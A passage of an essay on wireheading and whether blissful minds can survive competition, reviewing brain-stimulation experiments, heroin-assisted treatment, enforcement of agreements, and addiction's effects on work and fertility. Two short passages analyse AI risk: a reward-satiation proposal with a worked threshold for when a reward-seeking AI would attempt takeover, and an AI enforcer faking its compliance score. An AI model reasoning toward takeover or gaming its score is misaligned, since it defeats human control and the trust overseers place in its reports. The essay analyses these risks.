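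The strategy also fails against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a galaxy would let an agent reach others sooner and claim an extra half a galaxy. A hedonist would lose by this, because it wants to use the first galaxy for pleasure. A locust would do it anyway and get ahead, and the hedonist could match it only by burning the resources it was saving.

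Carlsmith admits choosing locusts to make the assumption fail, but also sees a steady pressure in their direction, since an agent may gain an advantage by coming to value power for its own sake. The saver is exposed to this pressure for as long as it saves, so after a thousand years of putting growth first, it might no longer want the bliss.

### Pleasure as wages

A mind that gets pleasure only for working doesn't have to postpone all of it. Experimenters have rewarded animals for work by stimulating their brains directly.

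Talwar, Xu and Hawley (2002), in *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, steered rats from as far as 500 metres away. According to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, the team fitted five rats with electrodes and electronic backpacks. They cued the rats by stimulating brain areas that process touch from the whiskers, and rewarded them by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway involved in reward. The team first trained the rats in a figure-eight maze, as Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* describes, and could then steer them in the open. The rats climbed through piles of broken concrete and entered brightly lit spaces they normally avoid.

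According to Innovations Report, even continuous stimulation could not make a rat jump from a dangerous height. The article also quotes Talwar as saying that the rats lived as long as normal and behaved like any others without their backpacks. So the reward overcame some fears without removing the rats' sense of danger. But the five rats were following directions from an operator who did most of the thinking, so they show only that brain reward can make an animal obedient.

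*High-Yield Methods for Accurate Two-Alternative Visual Psychophysics in Head-Fixed Mice* (Burgess, Lak and colleagues, 2017) describes a harder task. A striped pattern, sometimes faint and hard to see, appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a small steering wheel to bring it to the centre. Most of the mice worked for drops of water and had limited access to water otherwise. Three mice could drink freely at home and worked only for a click and about half a second of laser pulses, which activated dopamine neurons that the experimenters had made sensitive to light.

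After a few days of training, these three often completed more than 900 trials in a session, with over 75% correct. They learned faster than the mice that worked for water, and they did almost twice as many trials per session. Burgess and colleagues followed one of them for ten weeks, and the method kept working. A mouse that completed 900 trials with 75% correct would receive only about six minutes of stimulation in a session, so the reward took up very little working time.

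This is the best evidence in the section that artificial reward can support careful work, though it comes from only three animals. It may not apply to bliss, however. On Robinson and Berridge's account, dopamine produces "wanting" more than "liking", so the mice may have been highly motivated without feeling much pleasure. The click also seems to have mattered, because a mouse that received the stimulation without the click never learned the task.

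In both experiments, someone else controlled the stimulation. An animal with its own lever could have gotten the reward without doing the work. Rewarding work with pleasure therefore requires an employer who can keep the worker away from the switch and can tell good work from bad. Africa and Ting's language model grades its own summaries, so its setup meets neither condition.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes a different way to reward AI systems that want reward. The developers would give the AI nearly the maximum reward for every task unless they caught it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. Most of the AI's reward would therefore not depend on how well it worked, whereas the mice were rewarded according to how much they did.

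The proposal compares such an AI to a dog. A hungry dog works hard for food while the trainer is watching, but is less useful when it is out of sight or has found a spilled bag of food. A well-fed dog has less reason to cheat. Similarly, an AI that already has its reward might attend to work that nobody can easily check. But Redwood Research also warns that such an AI might try less hard, and that once its easily satisfied desires are met, more ambitious ones could determine its behaviour.

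The arrangement fails if the AI can take the reward for itself. In one version, the AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep delivering the reward. It would need about an 89% chance of success if it were 90% confident in them, but only about 50% if it were 50% confident. Developers who sometimes fail to deliver the reward therefore make a takeover more attractive. Redwood Research does not expect even reliable rewards to restrain an AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity.

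### Rationed access

A ration limits pleasure without tying it to work. The closest human example is supervised heroin treatment, in which clinics give heroin to people with addictions that other treatments haven't helped. Patients typically visit up to three times a day, take each dose in front of staff, and take none home.

Wim van den Brink led two Dutch trials, published in 2003, with a total of 549 people who were already receiving methadone, a longer-acting substitute for heroin. The researchers compared a year of methadone alone with a year of methadone and heroin. They counted patients as better if their physical health, mental health or social functioning improved by at least 40% without a serious decline elsewhere. Among people who inhaled their heroin, 50% of those given both drugs got better, against 27% of those given methadone alone. Among people who injected it, the figures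 were 56% and 31%. When the clinics stopped providing heroin, 82% of the patients who had benefited from it quickly got worse.

A German trial led by Christian Haasen, with 1,015 participants, found a smaller benefit to health over a year. Health improved in 80% of those assigned to heroin and 74% of those assigned to methadone. The difference was larger for illegal drug use, which fell in 69% of the heroin group and 55% of the methadone group. In the heroin group, 67% stayed in treatment for the full year, compared with 40% in the methadone group.

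The treatment seems to reduce crime substantially. In a 2005 cost analysis of the Dutch trials, Marcel Dijkgraaf and colleagues estimated that adding heroin cost about €16,000 more per patient per year but reduced the damage to victims of crime by about €25,000, a net saving for society.

The evidence on employment is weaker. Among patients who stayed in the Swiss programme of the mid-1990s for 18 months, the share with permanent jobs rose from 14% to 32%, and the share with illegal or semi-legal income fell from 69% to 10%. But the programme had no comparison group, its patients also received medical and social support, and those who stayed may have been the ones doing best. Even among them, about two-thirds had no permanent job, and several clinic visits a day must make it harder to keep one.

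These results show that a controlled supply can make someone with a severe addiction healthier and less costly to others. But the trials compared heroin with methadone, so they don't show that rationed users can compete with people who never started. Patients who have used heroin for years may also get more relief than bliss from it. Their rapid decline after the Dutch clinics stopped supplying heroin suggests that the ration managed their dependence without ending it, so they still needed the supply.

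A mind that rationed its own bliss would have no such clinic. It could still limit its losses by scheduling the bliss, as Leona and Link do with their blissful nights, but it would have to stop on time every day.

### Agreement among competitors

If rivals agree to slow down, a mind can enjoy itself without falling behind. Suppose two competitors each spend 30 of their 100 units of income on an arms race. If both stop, neither loses ground, and each has 30 more units for bliss or anything else. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about problems of this kind because everyone involved would prefer to solve them. A locust would not want to stop, because it likes the race.

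Such agreements don't always need a government. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who limited the number of fishing licences in the 1970s and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, but it helped that they could see one another's boats and that they all wanted fish the following year.

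Competitors who trust each other less face a commitment problem. Assadi imagines two countries that agree one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They might avoid fighting by dividing the disputed resources 60 to 40. But the favoured country would then be stronger and could demand more. A blissful group that bought peace by giving up territory would have the same worry, especially if its neighbour used the territory to grow.

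One remedy Assadi discusses is for each side to deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the agreement. Another is for the two sides to build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement automatically. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the design, which is difficult. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear warhead inspection software that looked trustworthy but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling a weapon it had kept.

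Agreement would be easier if everyone came to want the same things. Assadi considers this possible, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* expects only very limited convergence. People already agree that health and wealth are valuable, but these are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist and a locust would both want more energy, which would give them a reason to fight.

A world government could impose limits on competitors who would not agree to them, and protect the property of blissful enclaves. Assadi describes two ways one might arise. National elites could gradually hand power to international bodies, which today can usually offer or withhold benefits but can't use force. Or one country could grow so quickly that it could conquer the rest. Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1% to about 15% after the industrial revolution began there, and a similar acceleration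 might take a country from 15% to 95%. The second route favours whoever grows fastest, so a blissful society is unlikely to set the rules.

The government would also need a great deal of power. Carlsmith thinks it might have to forbid people from creating locust-like agents, and perhaps limit reproduction, military strength and the settlement of space. Carlsmith finds this frightening but thinks the best futures probably require some of it. *On Evolved Values* (Hanson, 2021) concludes that our descendants will mainly value reproduction unless someone stops evolution.

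Someone has to stay sober enough to enforce the agreement. Enforcers who share the bliss may stop watching for cheats. But if they abstain, they have most of the weapons and live differently from the people they protect, so they could become the productive competitor that the agreement was meant to restrain. One compromise is to give enforcers a high hedonic baseline, so that they enjoy life but still feel worse when they find a violation.

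AI enforcers might be more reliable than people. Assadi points out that they don't have to age or die, and that someone might reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. But an enforcer whose goal was a high compliance score could fake the score, as Ring and Orseau's agent does with its delusion box. The enforcer's goal would have to be about what people actually do, and whoever had the power to reset it would also have to stay out of bliss.

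Even honest enforcers may deteriorate over time. Assadi cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that a world government might "rot" without competition. Like Bostrom's singleton, a blissful world government would be free to stagnate, which is part of its appeal, but nobody outside would expose its failures or replace it. Carlsmith accepts that, if aliens exist, a civilisation that had restrained its own competition could lose to one that had not, though he guesses that life is too rare for the two to meet.

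The agreement also has to last. If it has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving for 10,000. For a 37% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in a million. The blissful could survive a collapse if they can start competing again, but they would have to do so before their rivals got far ahead, and they would have gone a very long time without practice.

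## Does direct brain stimulation crowd out everything else?

Saving, scheduling and rationing pleasure all require a mind that can stop when something more important comes up. Some rats that could press a lever to stimulate their own brains gave up food to do it, but only under particular conditions, and many others in the same experiments kept eating. The best-known version of this evidence, in which the rat presses the lever until it starves, leaves out those differences. A teaching text from ENS Lyon, for example, says that such a rat stimulates itself constantly and no longer takes the time even to eat.

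### The rats that starved

In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, James Olds describes giving the first rat half a second of current whenever it walked into one corner of a large enclosure. After the first pulse, the rat wandered off and came back, and after the third, it stayed. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then showed that such pulses could work as a reward. These experiments established that rats wanted the current, but not what they would give up for it.

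How much a rat wanted the current depended on where the electrode was. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes an early test of 76 electrodes. Rats stimulated themselves repeatedly through 36 of them, avoided stimulation through 11, and didn't seem to care about the other 29.

The position of the electrode also affected whether a rat ever had enough. One rat had an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger and thirst. It pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode further forward pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for an hour or the whole day, so unlimited access took little time from its other activities.

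Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, made rats choose between stimulation and their one chance to eat each day. Some gave up the food to keep working for stimulation, mainly when the electrode was in the medial forebrain bundle, the reward pathway that Talwar's team used to steer rats. Olds describes a similar experiment in which rats had access to food for 45 minutes a day and would have died if the experimenter had not stepped in.

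The short mealtime matters a great deal because these rats had to eat a whole day's food in one session, so every minute at the stimulation lever took time from their only meal. A rat that can eat at any time loses nothing important by pressing a lever for an hour. The rats that gave up food put the next pulse ahead of staying alive. A patient hedonist would have eaten in order to survive and get more pulses later. But the experiment doesn't show that the rats would have starved if food had always been within reach.

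A rat that Valenstein and Beer described in 1964 suggests that direct brain stimulation might not crowd out everything else. It pressed for stimulation an average of 29.2 times a minute for 20 days, or about 840,000 times. No rat can live for 20 days without water, so it must have stopped to drink, and it almost certainly ate and slept as well. The average leaves plenty of time for this. Olds often recorded 5,000 presses an hour from rats with electrodes near the back of the hypothalamus. At that speed, a rat would need a little over eight hours a day to match the average.

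### Stimulation that the rat doesn't have to press for

One early explanation of self-starvation was that the current made rats feel full by imitating the signal that normally follows a meal. G. Spies suggested this after finding in 1965 that hungry rats preferred stimulation to food only if their electrodes were in the part of the hypothalamus then known as the feeding centre.

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this with 16 rats. The rats went without water for 23 and a half hours a day, then spent half an hour in a box with two levers on opposite walls. One lever gave water and the other about a third of a second of brain stimulation. Rossi and Stutz later repeated the test with food. Eight of the rats almost completely neglected the water, and the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept eating and drinking at a steady rate.

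Rossi and Stutz had recorded the timing of every press for stimulation. On later days, they switched off the stimulation lever and played the recording back, so that each rat received the same pulses without pressing. The rats that had neglected food and water now ate and drank about as much as they had before stimulation was available. The current had evidently not removed their hunger or thirst. They had neglected food and water because they preferred to spend the half hour pressing for stimulation.

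This is good evidence for distinguishing a mind that has to stimulate itself from one in constant bliss. The pulses disrupted rats' eating when the rats had to press for them, but not when the same pulses came automatically. However, the pulses had gaps between them, the sessions were short, and pulses a rat chooses may feel different from those it doesn't. So the result makes it more plausible, but doesn't show, that a mind in constant bliss could look after itself.

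Seven of the eight rats that neglected food had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, and the eighth had one in a nearby region. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. The eight had also pressed faster for stimulation before they had to choose. Rossi and Stutz suspect that stimulating the bundle simply produces a stronger reward, because its fibres are tightly packed there and a single electrode can reach many of them. They could not separate the effect of the electrode's site from the effect of the reward's strength.

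### Animals that accept pain

Experimenters can also test how much pain an animal will endure for a reward. Olds put a lever at each end of a box and an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one end, and then had to cross the grid for three more. Well-fed rats crossed for stimulation at shock levels that stopped hungry rats from crossing for food. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* includes an unpublished story about macaques that would not let go of the device that triggered their stimulation. In the story, a mechanic at an air-force base pulled it away with a motor from an aeroplane's landing gear.

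An electrode excites every kind of nerve cell near its tip, so experiments with electrodes can't show which cells are responsible. Newer experiments use a virus to make only dopamine neurons sensitive to light, and the animal then works for pulses from a laser. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, found that this stimulation was enough, without any drug, to make mice compulsive, meaning they kept working for the pulses despite punishment.

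But many mice do not become compulsive. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained mice to poke their noses into a hole for three seconds of laser stimulation to the brain. They then paired every third reward with a half-second shock to the feet. In the first group, 19 of 38 mice carried on, and the other 19 soon cut back. In two later groups, 6 of 20 and 12 of 24 persisted. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* reports that 8 of 35 mice persisted when the reward was cocaine.

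The persistent mice didn't seem to want the laser more than the others did. When Yang and colleagues kept raising the number of pokes needed for each reward, both groups gave up at about the same point. Both groups also reacted equally quickly to a hot surface, so the persistent mice were not less sensitive to pain in general. But the persistent mice had taken more laser rewards during training, before any shocks, and Yang and colleagues suggest that these mice were already acting more from habit.

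The difference may lie in how the brain responds to danger. The superior colliculus, a midbrain region that combines information from the senses and helps trigger freezing and flight, responded less to the shocks in the persistent mice. When Yang and colleagues suppressed it with a drug that acted only on cells they had altered, the number of persistent mice in the group of 20 rose from 6 to 16. When they made it more active in the group of 24, the number fell from 12 to 7, a smaller and less certain change. Suppressing the region did not make the laser itself more rewarding. A reward can seemingly take over an animal's behaviour because punishment has too little effect on it, even if the reward is no stronger than before.

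*Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli et al., 2018) identified another part of the mechanism. Persistent mice had stronger connections between the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in decision-making, and the dorsal striatum, which is involved in selecting actions. Strengthening these connections in mice that had stopped made them compulsive, and weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

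According to NCCR Synapsy, a Swiss research network, the mice in that study were genetically identical. This is a problem for the argument about selection, because if the compulsive mice differed from the others only by chance, removing them would not make the next generation more resistant. People differ genetically, so selection could have more effect on them, but these experiments show that large differences in susceptibility can arise without any genetic difference.

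They also provide little evidence about starvation. Yang's mice had as much food as they wanted in their home cages and spent only an hour a day on the task during training and punishment. A mouse that accepts a brief, fairly weak shock for a reward may still stop to eat.

### Whether the pressing rat is happy

An animal can work hard for something without enjoying it. The lever-pressing rats might be an example of wanting without much liking, although Olds thought that his first rat had "an excited and happy look." The dopamine-depleted rats described earlier showed the opposite, since they still liked sugar but never went looking for it.

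Part of the evidence comes from electrodes that make rats eat. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when the current came on also pressed a lever rapidly to get the current. In 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether both effects could occur because the current makes food taste better. They watched rats' faces as the rats tasted sweet and bitter liquids. The current made the rats eat eagerly, but it did not increase their expressions of enjoyment, and it sometimes increased their expressions of dislike. The rats apparently wanted the food more without liking it more.

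Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, tried a more direct test. Their mice readily learned to press a lever to get five seconds of laser light aimed at dopamine neurons, and they pressed as much in a second hour as in the first. For four of the mice, the experimenters then made the laser stay on for as long as the mouse held the lever down. If the light felt good, these mice should have learned to hold on. Over six days, they pressed just as often but held the lever for shorter and shorter periods.

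Rossi and colleagues conclude that the mice were not pressing for an immediate sensation of pleasure. They accept that the pleasure might come later, or that the mice might have enjoyed the sudden drop in dopamine at the end of a pulse. The test also involved only four mice and one group of neurons. In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal describes rats that behave differently. If the experimenter chooses the site and the current carefully, a rat will start a long burst of electrical stimulation and won't press a second lever that would end it. If the experimenter interrupts the burst, the rat rushes back to restart it. This looks more like enjoyment, though a strong drive to continue would produce the same behaviour.

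Different neurons in the same small region can also have different effects. Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018) found in *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens* that mice worked intensely to excite one type of neuron and were ambivalent about another. An ordinary electrode would probably excite both, which could produce a mixture of attraction and discomfort.

If the starving rat is driven mostly by wanting, it is a poor model of a blissful mind and more like someone who can't stop checking a phone. The danger would come from the extra wanting, so a designer might avoid it by increasing liking without increasing wanting. This is harder than it sounds because natural rewards usually affect both, and nobody has shown that a brain can sustain very intense liking for months without any change in what it pursues.

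### People with electrodes

People can say what stimulation feels like, but the evidence comes from a few patients, many of them seriously ill. Robert Heath's group at Tulane University did the most famous experiments. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes one from 1963, in which a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight parts of his brain could stimulate those parts with a lever and a button.

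Like the starving rats, he kept pressing instead of eating. When he hadn't eaten for seven hours, the experimenters brought in an attractive tray of food, and he glanced at it repeatedly but went on pressing at the same rate. He also kept pressing after they turned off the current, for as many as 2,000 presses, until they told him to stop. He then ate heartily, and he later said he had known he could stop to eat. Since he didn't eat even when the current was off, he may have been trying to do what the experimenters wanted.

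In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath reported on two patients and concluded that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient, whom José Delgado also discusses in *Physical Control of the Mind*, had narcolepsy, which made him fall asleep suddenly. For 17 weeks he carried a small stimulator that counted how often he pressed each of several buttons. His favourite made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. This sounds much more like wanting than bliss. The same button greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a practical reason to press it, and it may well have left him more capable than before.

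The closest human case to Niven's miner is a woman Russell Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986. She had an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic feelings, and she came to stimulate herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back.

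Her case shows that a person can lose most of a normal life to a stimulator, even when no short daily mealtime forces a choice between stimulation and food. She asked others to restrain her, which suggests that she didn't approve of her own behaviour. But this is a single case, and other patients with electrodes for pain did not generally end up this way.

Deep brain stimulation is an established treatment for movement disorders, and doctors have also tried it for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A device under the skin sends current to the brain, usually continuously, and a doctor sets the strength. The patient's stimulation is therefore more like what the rats received during Rossi and Stutz's playback than what they gave themselves by pressing the lever.

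Some doctors treat depression that hasn't responded to other treatments by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, the same site where stimulation led rats to starve. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* contrasts how hard rats work for this stimulation with how depressed patients may struggle to pursue even urgent goals. If underactive reward circuits contribute to depression, stimulating them might help patients do more. In a small trial that Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues published in 2013, six of seven patients improved substantially, most of them within days. The trial had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the current, but the results suggest that stimulating this pathway doesn't automatically make people abandon everything else.

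In 2012, Matthis Synofzik and colleagues described a man receiving stimulation of the nucleus accumbens for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. At a high setting he felt an almost overwhelming ecstasy, but he also became more anxious, so he and his doctor settled on a lower one. The next day he asked for slightly more current so he could go home somewhat happier, but the doctor refused. He preferred moderate happiness to the maximum, which a simple pleasure-maximiser would not do, although he did want more than he had and his doctor controlled the setting.

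### What makes an animal stop

Stimulation has to be strong to displace other rewards. In an experiment that Shizgal describes, rats chose between a sugar solution and stimulation of the hypothalamus. When the stimulation was fairly weak, they took the sugar, although they had worked vigorously for the same stimulation when there was no sugar. When the stimulation was strong enough, they chose it every time. They seemed to compare the two rewards on a single scale and take the larger.

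Feeding an animal until it is full reduces its interest in food much more than its interest in stimulation. When Shizgal and a colleague let a large amount of sugar solution build up in the rats' guts, the solution became much less attractive and sometimes unpleasant, but the stimulation kept most or all of its appeal. Shizgal thinks this is because the current enters the brain's system for judging value after the point where hunger and fullness act. The rat receives a signal that something valuable has happened, but no information about what it was, so it can't tell that it has had enough.

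However, animals cut back on stimulation more than on food when each reward takes more work. If a rat must earn all its food in the test box, and each pellet begins to require more presses, the rat presses more and eats almost as much as before. In experiments by Steven Hursh and Benjamin Natelson, published in 1981, rats took much less stimulation as the number of presses it required rose. Rossi's mice kept up their supply when the requirement rose from one press to three and then five, but slowed down quickly when each reward took five more presses than the last. A mind might therefore ignore stimulation that took an hour's work to get, even if it would starve for stimulation that took no effort.

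Recent stimulation also affects what an animal chooses. Shizgal cites two experiments in which thirsty rats chose between water and stimulation. They chose stimulation if they had just received a free burst of it, and water otherwise. This is a problem for a mind that plans to work all day and wirehead in the evening, because it might easily wait until evening but then struggle to stop.

Crowding-out is therefore most likely when stimulation is strong, immediate and easy to get, the animal has just had some, and its other needs can't wait. A commercial brain implant could meet all but the last condition, because electricity costs very little and users would presumably pay for strong, immediate effects. But most people can eat at any hour, so an implant would be more likely to take up their time than to starve them. Someone who spent 8 of 16 waking hours on stimulation could keep this up indefinitely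 without starving. However, if their income and savings depended on the remaining hours, wealth that had been growing by 5% a year might now grow by about 2.5%. After 50 years, a rival without an implant who started with the same wealth and kept growing it by 5% a year would be more than three times as rich.

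## How much does drug addiction cost in work and children?

Too few people have had pleasure-producing electrodes to show how such devices would affect a population. Drug addiction is the nearest natural substitute, because addictive drugs act directly on the brain's reward system and public records cover very large numbers of users. However, drugs can kill and are often illegal, so part of the harm from addiction has little to do with reward. Drugs also run out and cost money, which limits how much people take, whereas an implant's current might do neither. Robinson and Berridge's account implies that people with addictions want drugs much more than they enjoy them, so addiction is better evidence about self-stimulators than about minds at constant bliss.

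### Work

The share of Americans who have a job or are looking for one has fallen since 2000. Krueger (2018), in *Where Have All the Workers Gone?*, attributes most of the decline since 2007 to an ageing population and other long-running trends, but opioid painkillers seem to have contributed. Krueger found that this share fell more in counties where doctors prescribed more opioids. According to Brookings' summary of the research, *Where have all the workers gone?* (2017), the rise in prescriptions between 1999 and 2015 could account for about 43% of the fall among men. The summary gave 20% until a 2019 correction fixed an error in Krueger's calculations.

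A correlation between opioid prescribing and joblessness across counties can't show that opioids put people out of work. Brookings' *How the opioid epidemic has affected the U.S. labor force, county-by-county* (2017) reports that nearly half of the men aged 25 to 54 outside the labour force took pain medication every day, and that 40% said pain prevented them from accepting a job. Pain could have caused both the prescriptions and the joblessness, and losing a job can also lead people to drugs. Krueger's evidence suggests that prescribing differs between counties largely because doctors have different habits, not because residents have different illnesses. That strengthens the case that opioids reduced employment, but it doesn't settle whether the drug use or the joblessness came first.

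Later studies give better evidence of causation by comparing places where the supply of opioids differed. When the opioid painkiller OxyContin was launched, some states required doctors to write such prescriptions in triplicate. Less of the drug went to those states, and opioid use stayed lower there for years. *The Effects of the Opioid Crisis on Employment* (Mukherjee, Sacks and Yoo, 2025) finds that jobless people in these states returned to work about 10% faster than those elsewhere, which would raise employment by 1.1 percentage points in the long run. *The Labor Supply Consequences of the Opioid Crisis* (Powell, 2022) also uses OxyContin's launch and concludes that the crisis meaningfully reduced the national supply of labour.

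An effect of 1.1 points is surprisingly large. *Opioids and Post-COVID Labor-Force Participation* (Chiocchio, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys in which only 0.84% of people in the average state had an opioid use disorder in 2017–18. Even if all of them stopped working, employment would fall by less than a percentage point. Surveys probably miss many users, and opioids may also keep people who don't meet the definition of addiction out of work.

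The effect also differs between men and women. *Opioids and the Labor Market* (2022) finds that where local prescribing is 10% higher, labor force participation is 0.53 percentage points lower among men but only 0.10 points lower among women. An earlier version of the paper cites a study by Janet Currie and colleagues in which more prescribing slightly increased women's employment, perhaps because some people can work only with pain relief.

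Addiction may reduce work more in a crisis. Chiocchio and colleagues find no sign that states with more opioid deaths in 2017 had lower labor force participation just before the COVID-19 pandemic. After the pandemic began, participation in a state with opioid deaths one standard deviation higher was about 0.9 percentage points further below its earlier trend. More people in states with many opioid deaths left work because of disability, and the effect was clear only among people without a college degree. A population with many users might therefore keep up with its rivals in ordinary years but fall behind in a crisis.

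The cost looks less certain in records of individuals. *Early substance use disorders and subsequent NEET-not in education, employment or training* (Manhica, Yacamán-Méndez and colleagues, 2023) followed 463,087 Swedes born between 1981 and 1987. Of the men diagnosed with a substance use disorder between the ages of 17 and 24, about 24% later spent at least one year out of work, education and training, compared with 13% of other men. For women, the figures were 42% and 34%.

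But when the researchers compared brothers, men with a disorder had only 39% higher odds of such a year. After they also adjusted for other psychiatric diagnoses, the odds were 10% higher, which could easily be chance. So family background and mental illness may explain much of the difference.

This doesn't show that addiction is harmless. The comparison included only 215 cases among men, so the result is compatible with odds from 18% lower to 48% higher. Drug use can also cause psychiatric illness, in which case adjusting for the illness hides some of the harm. Manhica and colleagues also left out everyone who had spent a year out of work and education before turning 25, which probably excluded many of the people whom drugs had harmed most.

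### Early death

*Estimating the impact of drug use on US mortality, 1999-2016* (Glei and Preston, 2020) estimates that drugs contributed to 141,695 deaths among Americans aged 15 to 64 in 2016. This is 2.2 times the number officially coded as drug deaths, because it includes deaths from other causes that tend to rise where drug deaths do. Total overdose deaths rose from about 70,000 in 2019 to more than 106,000 a year in 2021 and 2022.

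Some of these people might have died early even without drugs. *Associations between illicit drug use in early adulthood and mortality* covers 11,250 members of a national birth cohort, of whom 129 died over about seven years. Users of heroin, crack and several other drugs were more likely to die. Adjusting for childhood poverty weakened the links by at most 10%, but adjusting for mental health in adulthood weakened them by 32% to 74%. As with work, poor mental health could cause drug use, result from it, or both.

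Selection depends on the age at which people die as well as how many die. Someone who dies of an overdose at 50 has usually had all the children they were going to have. Their death may hurt those children's prospects, but it has much less effect on the next generation than a death at 20.

### Children

The best figures on reproduction come from *Fecundity of Patients With Schizophrenia, Autism, Bipolar Disorder, Depression, Anorexia Nervosa* (Power, Kyaga and colleagues, 2013), which used national registers to study about 2.3 million people born in Sweden between 1950 and 1970. Of these, 55,933 had a hospital diagnosis of substance abuse, including alcohol abuse. Men with the diagnosis had 22% fewer children than men in general, and women with it had 8% fewer than women in general. Their unaffected brothers had 3% more children than average, and their unaffected sisters had 5% more.

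The average ratio for users of both sexes is about 0.82. If all their children also used drugs and nobody else started, users' share of the population would halve in about three and a half generations. But users' siblings carry many of the same genes, so Power and colleagues combine the two groups to estimate how the frequency of those genes changes.

A rough version of the published calculation sets the average at one child per person. For every 100 users, there were about 146 unaffected siblings. The users have about 82 children, 18 fewer than average, and the siblings have about 152, 6 more than average. Together, the two groups have 12 fewer children than the 246 expected, a shortfall of about 5%. The published calculation, which weights each group by its average number of children, gives a fall of 3%, from 6.6% of one generation to 6.4% of the next. At that rate, the share would halve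 in about 23 generations, or nearly 700 years.

Power and colleagues conclude that the siblings' extra children almost entirely offset the users' missing ones. This seems too strong. In the rough calculation, the siblings offset only a third of the loss, and the total looks small partly because it is spread over 246 people instead of 100. The calculation also treats siblings as carrying as many of the relevant genes as users do. They probably carry fewer, so selection against the genes could be stronger than the 3% suggests.

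The study is also limited because it counts children rather than grandchildren, and the registers may miss some children of fathers with chaotic lives. Hospital records pick out the more severe cases, so people who use drugs without ending up in hospital might have more children than these figures imply.

Family background explains some of the link between addiction and childlessness, but not most of it, at least for men dependent on alcohol. *Evidence from Finland and Sweden on the relationship between early-life diseases* (Liu, Akimova and colleagues, 2023) compared 77,622 childless men with their brothers who had children. It counted a diagnosis only if it came at least a year before the brother with children became a father, or by the same age in the childless brother. Alcohol dependence multiplied the odds of childlessness by 2.9 between brothers and by 3.8 between unrelated men. About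 25% of all the men in the study had no children, so an odds ratio of 2.9 would leave roughly half of alcohol-dependent men childless.

Many of these men never found a partner. Another hospital diagnosis, acute alcohol intoxication, multiplied men's odds of childlessness by 4.7, but only by 2.4 among men who had a partner. Liu and colleagues also find that early death explains part of the effect. A wirehead who stayed healthy and good company might avoid much of this cost, but one who sat in an armchair with a droud would not.

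### Whether genes for drug use are becoming rarer

Addiction runs in families. In *The familial aggregation and co-aggregation of drug use disorder*, Kendler, Abrahamsson and colleagues (2025) found that 19.4% of the siblings of Swedes with a drug use disorder had one too, compared with 5.4% of the siblings of similar people without one. The gap widened among people born after about 1965, probably because drugs became easier to get and less shameful to use.

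Kendler and colleagues cite a similar pattern in smoking. Genes explained almost none of the differences in regular tobacco use among Swedish women born early in the twentieth century, few of whom smoked. They explained about 60% among women born around the middle of the century, when smoking had become acceptable. Selection can't do much about a weakness for a drug until people can get it, so a new kind of wireheading could spread for some time before resistance to it did.

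If drug use reduces fertility, genetic variants that encourage it should become rarer. *Associations between health behaviours, fertility and reproductive outcomes* found that Norwegian mothers who had ever smoked had about 0.10 fewer children than those who hadn't, and fathers who had smoked had about 0.02 fewer. But in British data, variants that make people more likely to start smoking were associated with having about 0.28 more children for each standard deviation in the likelihood of smoking, which suggests that these variants are becoming more common. Variants for heavier drinking had no clear effect on the number of children.

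The British estimate uses Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited variants as a substitute for an experiment. It isolates the effect of smoking only if the variants don't affect family size in any other way. This is doubtful, because the same variants might also make people more impulsive. But a variant spreads if its carriers have more surviving children, whatever the reason, so the result still counts against the simple prediction.

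*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) reports a similar pattern among about 350,000 older British people. It uses polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. People with higher scores for starting to smoke young or for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder tended to have more children, while people with higher scores for education or earnings tended to have fewer.

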